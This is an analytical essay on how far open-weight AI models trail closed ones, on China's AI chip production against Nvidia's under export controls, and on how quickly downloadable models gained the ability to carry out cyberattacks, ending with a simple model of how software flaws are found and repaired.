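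On the firm's combined score, Kimi K3 passed Claude Fable 5 within two and a half months, as the rule predicts, though staff at SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and did not reach Fable 5's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it on 4 November, so the gap took at most 4.9 months to close. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. The closing time therefore ranges from two to five months, depending on the closed model and the index, which neither confirms the halving rule nor rules it out.

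### Lambert's perpetual catch-up

In February 2026 Lambert said the gap was holding steady at about six months, and he thought it most likely by far that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind. He was right about the direction, because nothing since then looks like the gap steadily closing. The size of the gap depends on the test. Raschka's figure of 93 days and Epoch AI's of four months are both well under six months, though Epoch's stricter figure is six. *How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks, put the lag on private tests at 8 to 10 months. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, where the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

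Lambert has argued that the headline index misses much of what the leading laboratories do well, so he would probably not accept it as a fair measure. Coding was an exception in the February forecast, because public code and easily checked answers would keep open models close behind. Dborin's coding results fit that prediction well.

By the middle of the year, Lambert expected American closed laboratories to "clearly draw ahead". He argued that companies that earn money from their models can keep paying for larger ones and learn from their customers' work. Chinese open-weight laboratories might have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and the effect would appear in their models three to nine months later, so the outcome should be visible in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag in November is weak evidence against his forecast so far.

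### The sawtooth

Developers release models one at a time, so a gap measured every day moves in jumps even if both sides improve steadily. Epoch AI's scores for the first five months of 2026 show these jumps.

| Date | New release | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | | 146.5 | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 |
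| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex (closed) | 148.2 | 155.9 | 7.7 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 148.2 | 156.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 148.2 | 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 149.9 | 157.7 | 7.8 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 151.6 | 159.4 | 7.8 |

The gap between open-weight and closed models was almost the same on 23 April as on 1 January, but forecasts made in between could have differed widely. Extending a straight line from 27 January through 5 March would have the gap widening by nearly 3 points a month, while extending one from 5 March through 20 April would have it closing by mid-July. Mozilla put the gap at five points on 1 September and noted that it resets with every release cycle.

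The time lag follows a different sawtooth pattern, because only a better open-weight model lowers it and a closed release leaves it unchanged. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in the summer. If nobody released a better open-weight model before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was between five and eight months on 3 November and fell to 64 days the next day. If Dborin's line had reached zero a month earlier, Lambert's forecast of six to nine months might have looked like the best one available.

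The measured lag also depends on how often closed developers release models. Suppose they improve steadily but release a model only every 213 days, the average that Cloutier and colleagues give for the first era. A new open-weight model usually falls between two closed models in ability, and its lag is counted from the release of the later, stronger one. This makes the lag about 107 days shorter on average than if closed developers released every small improvement. At the third era's average interval of 51 days, the lag is only about 26 days shorter. More frequent closed releases would therefore lengthen the measured lag by about 80 days even if followers were keeping up equally well. This may explain part of the growth since January 2025 that the 17-benchmark study found.

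### Straight line, steady lag or no change

In May 2026, a forecaster could have fitted a straight line to Epoch's estimates of the lag, which were 12, 3.5 and 4 months at months 0, 12 and 19. The best-fitting line falls by 0.46 months each month and reaches zero in mid-November 2026, within about two weeks of Dborin's date. The simplest alternative is to assume that the lag stays at the latest estimate, four months.

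The last two lag estimates are nearly equal, so their average, 3.75 months, is a reasonable value for S, the steady lag in the steady-lag model. The initial lag exceeded S by 8.25 months, so the model's predicted lag after a year is 3.75 + 8.25·e^(−12c) months.

| Closing rate, c | Lag after 12 months | Own progress, 1 − 3.75c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.2 months | 0.63 |
| 0.14 | 5.3 months | 0.48 |
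| 0.20 | 4.5 months | 0.25 |
| 0.27 | 4.1 months | 0 |

Closing rates below 0.14 put the lag outside Epoch's range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and rates above 0.27 would make the laggard's own progress negative. Between these rates, its own progress could be anything from zero to about half of the leader's speed. This range is too narrow, because it relies on the fall in the lag from 12 months to 3.5, most of which came from a change of method. Without the first estimate, the lag is steady, the record doesn't show what the closing rate is, and the model's forecast is practically the same as a forecast of no change.

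The table compares the forecasts with Raschka's 93 days, or 3.1 months.

| Forecast | Predicted lag on 3 December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin's line | 0 | 3.1 months too short |
| Line through Epoch's three estimates | 0 | 3.1 months too short |
| Steady lag, with c = 0.2 | 3.8 months | 0.7 months too long |
| No change since Epoch's May estimate | 4 months | 0.9 months too long |
| Dborin's flat average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months | Nearly 2 months too long |
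| Lambert | 6 to 9 months | 2.9 to 5.9 months too long |

The straight-line forecasts did worse than any forecast of a lag under six months. The ranking of the other forecasts means little, because they come from different indices and the outcome depended on when Moonshot released a model. The same comparison a month earlier could have nearly reversed their order.

Raschka's index supports the same reading over a longer period. The lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A straight line fitted to these four lags falls by less than a day a month and would reach zero in about ten years. That is hardly distinguishable from no trend, though Raschka chose to chart major releases, and other releases might give a different slope.

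For the straight line to be right, each new open-weight record would have had to arrive with a shorter lag than the last, until the lag reached zero. The steady-lag and no-change models are harder to tell apart because they differ only when something pushes the lag away from its usual level. If a closed developer made a sudden large advance, the steady-lag model would gain support if open-weight models then recovered by a constant percentage each month, while the no-change model would fit better if the wider gap persisted. The release of o1 in September 2024 was such an advance, and open-weight models recovered within about eight months. One recovery is not enough to estimate the closing rate, particularly when the followers had also just learned that the new method worked.

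Another straight-line forecast is still open. Mozilla fitted trends to the length of task that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months and open-weight models' every 3.9 months, with closed models ahead by a factor of 1.74, or about 4.4 months. The constant-rate formula gives

T = ln 1.74 / (ln 2/3.9 − ln 2/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months,

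which puts parity in about July 2027. Under the steady-lag model, open-weight models should still be about four months behind on that measure when the date arrives.

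## The gap in AI computing power between China and the United States

Chinese developers release most of the strongest open-weight models, but they work with far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added worldwide each year is about 2.5 times that of the year before. At that pace, roughly 60% of all capacity is less than a year old, so a country's share soon reflects its latest deliveries. China has to add 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before to keep its 10% share.

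### Why chips are harder to copy than models

A follower can copy a published training method or train on a stronger model's outputs. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can study the design of a chip from Nvidia, the American market leader. But it can't make a comparable chip without the right machines, enough memory and factories that produce few defective chips. In the gap equation, diffusion rises with the gap, but a wide gap in chips leaves a lot to copy without providing the equipment to copy it.

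An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. A factory assembles both into one package. If each input is measured by the number of chips it could support, then

finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies, memory, assembly capacity).

Increasing the supply of an input raises chip output only if that input is the scarcest. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million logic dies that year, enough for 750,000 of its two-die chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because there was too little memory.

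This rule makes growth uneven. When the scarcest input becomes plentiful, output rises quickly until another input runs short, and a forecaster who extrapolates from that rise will overestimate future output.

### Where the cap binds

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes each layer several times. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

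Older machines also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield below 50% on a process where TSMC achieved 90%. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137 mm² smartphone dies work, the same defect rate leaves about 35% of 400 mm² dies and 18% of 665 mm² dies working. Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 mm² to 400 mm² between its 2025 and 2026 chips, probably for this reason.

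**Wafers.** SMIC makes enough wafers for the chips Huawei can finish. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Lithography therefore limits how good each chip is more than how many Huawei can make.

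High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, after Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Huawei has used most of that stockpile, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters reported in late October that only 20% to 30% of these chips work, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix (cited in Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). In testing, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation.

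Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging chips, and export controls don't cover much of the equipment, so assembly does not currently limit China's output of AI chips. It could become the limit, because Huawei plans to put more silicon into each package to make up for its weaker manufacturing process.

Prices also suggest that memory is the bottleneck. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 did about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the ratio is about 6.3.

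### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip production from its memory supply. It divided the memory each source could provide by the memory each chip needs, then converted the chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The last column applies Epoch's conversion to each line.

| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
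| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch's total for Huawei is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. At the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share is only 6%.

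For later years, Epoch estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It started from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then allowed for yields, a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and a growing share of the memory going to Huawei's Chinese rivals. On these assumptions, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

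The 1% figure is for a scenario with no foreign memory and no chips that use low-power memory. Epoch also considered an implausibly large amount of smuggling, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's share in 2028 would still be only 11%.

Huawei's chips are forecast to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's in quality until at least 2030. Huawei's 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 did four years earlier. The first Ascend chip expected to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028. The performance gap widens over the same period. Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as powerful on paper as Huawei's, and will be about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

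Huawei links many more chips into a single fast system than Nvidia does, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip. But its software is much less mature, and Epoch thinks that, overall, Huawei's chips fall further short of Nvidia's in use than in their specifications.

### Fast growth and a falling share

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast that Huawei's output would be 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures deliberately assumed very high Chinese production. In the median case, Huawei's output would be under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

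With Epoch's conversion, McGuire's high case looks like this. The last column is the Nvidia output that the forecast shares imply.

| Year | Huawei chips | Huawei H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output | Implied Nvidia H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 0.6 million | 5% | 12 million |
| 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% | 32 million |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2.0 million | 2% | 100 million |

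Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its compute grows only 3.3-fold, or 82% a year, because the 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C it replaces. Nvidia's compute grows more than eightfold over the same period, mostly because each new chip is much more powerful, so Huawei's share falls by more than half. To hold its share, Huawei would have had to increase its compute by 190% a year.

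The estimates available by late 2026 are a partial check on this forecast, because the year isn't over and Epoch's figures are estimates too.

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
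| Huawei's share of compute, 2026 | Under 3% | 4% | Under 4% |

McGuire's median case was too low. The high case got the 2026 share almost right, but only because its errors largely cancelled out. It overstated Huawei's compute by nearly half and Nvidia's by about 40%.

Epoch's 2026 estimate may be slightly high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a supplier it had not named. If the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM are delayed until 2027, Huawei's share falls to about 3.3%.

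Another of the forecasts compared the chips themselves. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman noted that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips, the speed at which they read data, was growing about 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips. They wrote that parity could come as early as the next generation if this continued, but they expected export controls and low yields to prevent it. Even the constant-rate formula gives a longer wait. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, so

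T = ln 2.5 / (ln 1.24 − ln 1.13) ≈ 10 years.

The gap then widened. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's Rubin reads 22, a ratio of 5.5.

### Why Huawei's growth should slow

The follower gains on the leader in Epoch's scenario with only Chinese memory. Huawei's output rises about eightfold between 2026 and 2028 while Nvidia's rises about fourfold, so the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's falls by about half.

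| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

If Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte stayed at 2.7 times, the total gap in 2028 would be about 30 times. Nvidia's better chips cancel more than half of the gain in memory. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some uses, and its share rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

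If the total gap kept halving every two years, China would reach parity in about 2041. But much of the growth behind that trend can happen only once. CXMT's yield may rise from 25% to 70%, which would almost triple its usable output, but its yield can't triple again. CXMT can also move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM's share of CXMT's wafers will rise from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028, and Epoch extrapolates this to about 32% in 2030. After that, making more HBM increasingly requires new factories. Yields usually follow an experience curve, improving with practice, but SK Hynix has far more practice than CXMT.

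Epoch also made a rough calculation for 2030, assuming that Chinese firms devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. If Nvidia kept growing as fast as Epoch expects it to between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's output would be only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's in 2030, about the same share as today.

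### Imported and smuggled chips

China also buys chips abroad. According to one forecast from early 2026, it would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of that compute would come from Nvidia H200s bought legally and 25% from Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies.

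In January, the United States eased its rules on the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

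Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. If all ten approved buyers received that many, China got about 100,000, at $24,000 each. In the table, one B300 counts as 2.5 H100s or H200s because it is 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Source of compute in 2026 | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | Later estimate (B300-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s | 190,000 | 40,000 |
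| Ascends made in China | 80,000 | 350,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 50,000 | Unknown |

The forecast total was fairly accurate, but imports came to about a fifth of the forecast and Ascends to more than four times the forecast. The Ascend figures aren't fully comparable, since some of Epoch's Ascends may contain dies made in Taiwan. Counting a B300 as about 3.4 H100s, its value in 4-bit arithmetic, cuts the later estimates by about a quarter. The H200s in Hong Kong would have been enough to meet the import forecast, so the forecaster was roughly right about how many chips China could get but overestimated how many Beijing would let in.

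Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways, from allegations of diverted shipments, adjusted for false and missed cases, and from reports on how many vendors resell chips and how much they sell. The two estimates largely overlap. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total stock of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked backwards from the use of AI services and training and got between 560,000 and 2.8 million.

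Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which the US House Select Committee on the CCP lists among the ways around the controls. Counts by chip location don't include this compute in China's total, so the American lead in compute that developers can use is somewhat smaller than the figures of 72% and 10% suggest.

### Do export controls slow China down?

Export controls clearly widen the gap in the short run. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, it would obtain less than 4 times as much.

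Critics argue that the controls also guarantee Chinese manufacturers a market, which speeds up investment. Some evidence supports this. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its output of 7-nanometre chips in 2026 and that Beijing has steered demand towards domestic suppliers. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, many people in China have concluded that imported chips are useful but unreliable, because Washington can cut off the supply. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that analysts expect domestic firms to take a much larger share of the AI server market.

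It's hard to separate this effect from that of the AI boom, which would have encouraged investment anyway. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) attributes CXMT's profits to a worldwide memory shortage. Those profits could pay for its move into HBM.

On IFP's figures, an export ban cuts China's supply relative to America's by a factor of about 8. If the ban also made that relative supply grow 25% a year faster than it would have with imports, recovering the loss would take ln 8 / ln 1.25, or 9.3 years. If growth were 50% faster, it would take 5.1 years. The controls should therefore help the United States in 2028, but their effect on the balance in 2036 depends on how much they speed up Chinese investment. This comparison also assumes that Beijing would accept imports, which it mostly refused to do in 2026.

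### The case for a Chinese lead after 2030

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%, and expected little change through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares of AI supercomputer performance. Epoch's estimate of China's share is lower, at 10%, but it counts deliveries since 2022, so the difference doesn't show that China's share fell. The AI Futures Project expects significant numbers of fully Chinese chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces its export controls and extends them to more equipment. It concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came in the 2030s.

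A more optimistic forecast for China, in a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gives it a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when it might have its own EUV machines and American data centres might run short of electricity. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects Chinese firms to catch up on advanced HBM by 2028, but SMIC to remain constrained without EUV. CXMT would have to improve very quickly to meet that date for HBM.

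The electricity argument applies the scarcest-input rule to the United States. If power limits American data centres, extra Nvidia chips add nothing there. Suppose this held American purchases at Nvidia's 2028 output of about 100 million H100-equivalents a year. If Huawei produced 15 million in 2030 and doubled its output every year, it would match that level in about 2033. But American purchases would have to stay flat for five years, and nothing suggests that they will. Chips are still scarcer than power in the United States, and new capacity worldwide is growing 2.5-fold a year.

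Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, which doesn't require EUV. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, far beyond what SMIC can print in a single layer. Huawei has started with smartphone chips and won't use the method in an Ascend until 2030. Both layers have to work, which is harder to achieve with large dies. At the defect rate given earlier, about half of the two-layer smartphone chips would work, compared with 1% to 2% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips on a denser process in 2028.

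### Signs that the cap is lifting

Rising Ascend shipments would be weak evidence because Huawei relied heavily on foreign memory in 2025 and 2026. Figures on the scarce inputs would be stronger evidence.

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign that the cap is lifting |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM3E yield | 20–30% | Close to SK Hynix's 70% |
| CXMT wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month forecast for the end of 2026 | 100,000 a month before the end of 2028 |
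| Price of the Ascend 950DT | Up 20–50% in two months | Falling while shipments rise |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM | At most 240,000 of 1.5 million in 2026 | Most of them, confirmed by taking chips apart |
| SMIC's transistor density | 113 million per mm² | Well above the 137 million planned for its next process |

Equipment orders may give earlier warning. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond stacked dies, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Epoch calls this a noisy signal, and it relates to chips that are still years away.

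Data centres built with Chinese chips are a slower but more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. This growth of about 50% a year is well below the 150% at which new capacity is growing worldwide. To meet Epoch's 2028 scenario, Huawei would have to produce about 350,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2027, nearly three times the 2026 figure.

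## Attackers, defenders and the spread of cyber capabilities

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas governments can keep chipmaking machines out of a country. This matters most in cyber security, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws will also help criminals find them. Some AI companies therefore give their strongest hacking models to selected defenders first.

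The value of this head start depends on two gaps that people often treat as one. The access lag is the time until anyone can download a model as capable as the one those defenders have. The repair gap is the number of known but unfixed flaws. A long access lag helps little if software maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

The best-known head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated working attacks entirely by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, because it expected other developers to match the model eventually.

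### How far open-weight models trail on hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

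The four-month figure comes from tests on 70 separate tasks. The tasks range from 18 that a technically trained novice could usually solve to eight that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released on 16 June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan. The networks also have no active defenders.

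The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same result as AISI's task tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but overall only with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The model was therefore about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

A third method measures how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. Lyptus Research applied it to 291 tasks in spring 2026 and found that open-weight models lagged the best models by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. The length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models were managing tasks about half as long.

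That result depends heavily on the token budget. When the researchers raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks. At the measured doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag.

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, published in October, uses a version of its capabilities index built from cyber tests. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

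Epoch counted back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the day the open-weight model came out. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so by AISI's method Epoch's lag would be four to five months. This puts the two institutions' estimates much closer together than their headline figures.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
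| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, counted from October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| The same, counted from GLM-5.3's announcement | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4–5 months |

### Did open models catch Claude Mythos Preview?

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, expected open models to match Mythos Preview in another four to eight months, between October 2026 and February 2027. Counting AISI's 2025 figure for the lag, six to ten months, from April 2026 gives the same window, so his forecast amounted to assuming that the lag had not changed.

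The technology writer Ramez Naam gave a shorter figure of about four months, the same as the general lag Epoch AI had measured in May. That puts catch-up in early August if counted from Anthropic's announcement, or in October if counted from June. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. A forecaster who used that estimate anyway would have predicted August to November.

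In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubted that a Chinese developer could build a competitive frontier model soon, arguing that China lacked the chips and data. Seven weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai later released the weights.

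GLM-5.3 came out only 59 days after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training done after the base model is finished. It says that cyber skill developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, since Axios reports that the company had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. A follower that can improve this much without a new base model can close a gap faster than one that has to train a new one.

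Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on what "match" means.

| Meaning of "match" | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Finding known flaws, on a test called CyberGym | 84.5%, above Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 |
| Building complete attacks unaided | Strong, in the judgement of Anthropic's researchers, who compared it to Mythos Preview |
| Score on Epoch's cyber index | 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview |
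| Long attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular | 3 of 13 completed at least once, the best of any open model but behind the leaders |

The last result comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The CyberGym score is the weakest evidence of parity because the test leaves little room for strong models to differ. The best models already find more than 85% of the vulnerabilities in it, up from under 20% at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The five-point gap on Epoch's index may also be partly noise, because some scores are based on few tests.

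For a defender, the most useful definition of catch-up is probably the ability to build complete attacks, because once a downloadable model can do this, an attacker no longer needs the best model. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that comparable models "have now arrived". The trade press was a little more cautious, as in the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

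By this definition, the access lag was about 4.7 months, from 7 April to the release of the weights around 28 August. Two weeks of that were Z.ai's choice. Naam's figure was therefore close, if he was counting from April, and Mollick's range began at least a month too late. On Epoch's index, however, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, and Mollick's range, which runs until February, was still open. On either reading, open models still trailed the leaders. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

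These tests compare what models can do at their best. In its evaluation of Kimi K3, which it placed ahead of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models without the safeguards that their public versions carry, so an ordinary customer of a closed model gets less capability than the test scores imply.

### A stock of flaws and a queue of repairs

A simple model shows when a head start is useful. Suppose a body of software contains N flaws that nobody has found. Defenders find a share f of them each month, and new code adds w more. Each flaw they find joins a queue until maintainers fix it, and maintainers can fix at most m a month. The number of hidden flaws changes at the rate

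N′ = w − fN.

Let E be the number of open flaws, meaning the hidden ones plus those in the queue. It changes at the rate

E′ = w − (flaws fixed per month).

The search rate f does not appear in the second equation because finding a flaw only moves it from the hidden stock to the queue. The flaw stays open, and an attacker with an equally good model can still find it. A head start therefore reduces the danger only through repairs.

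Suppose the software starts with 10,000 hidden flaws and gains 100 a month. Before the new model, defenders found 1% of the flaws a month, or 100, which offset the new ones. The new model raises that share, and defenders have the model to themselves for five months. The table shows how many flaws are still open when attackers get it.

| Repairs possible per month | Defenders find 10% a month | 20% a month | 40% a month |
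|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,300 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 1,500 | 6,300 | 3,600 | 3,000 |

With 100 repairs a month, maintainers only keep pace with new code and gain nothing from the head start. With 500 they remove a fifth of the flaws, and better search makes no difference. Better search helps only near the bottom of the table, where maintainers have time to spare. An extra month of exclusive access lets maintainers remove m − w more flaws for as long as the queue lasts, which is 400 in the second row and none in the first.

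If repairs keep up indefinitely, the hidden stock falls towards w/f, or 500 flaws at a search rate of 20%. This floor resembles the steady lag in the gap equation, because at that level new flaws arrive as fast as defenders remove old ones. If maintainers can fix fewer than w flaws a month, the number of open flaws grows without limit, however good the search is.

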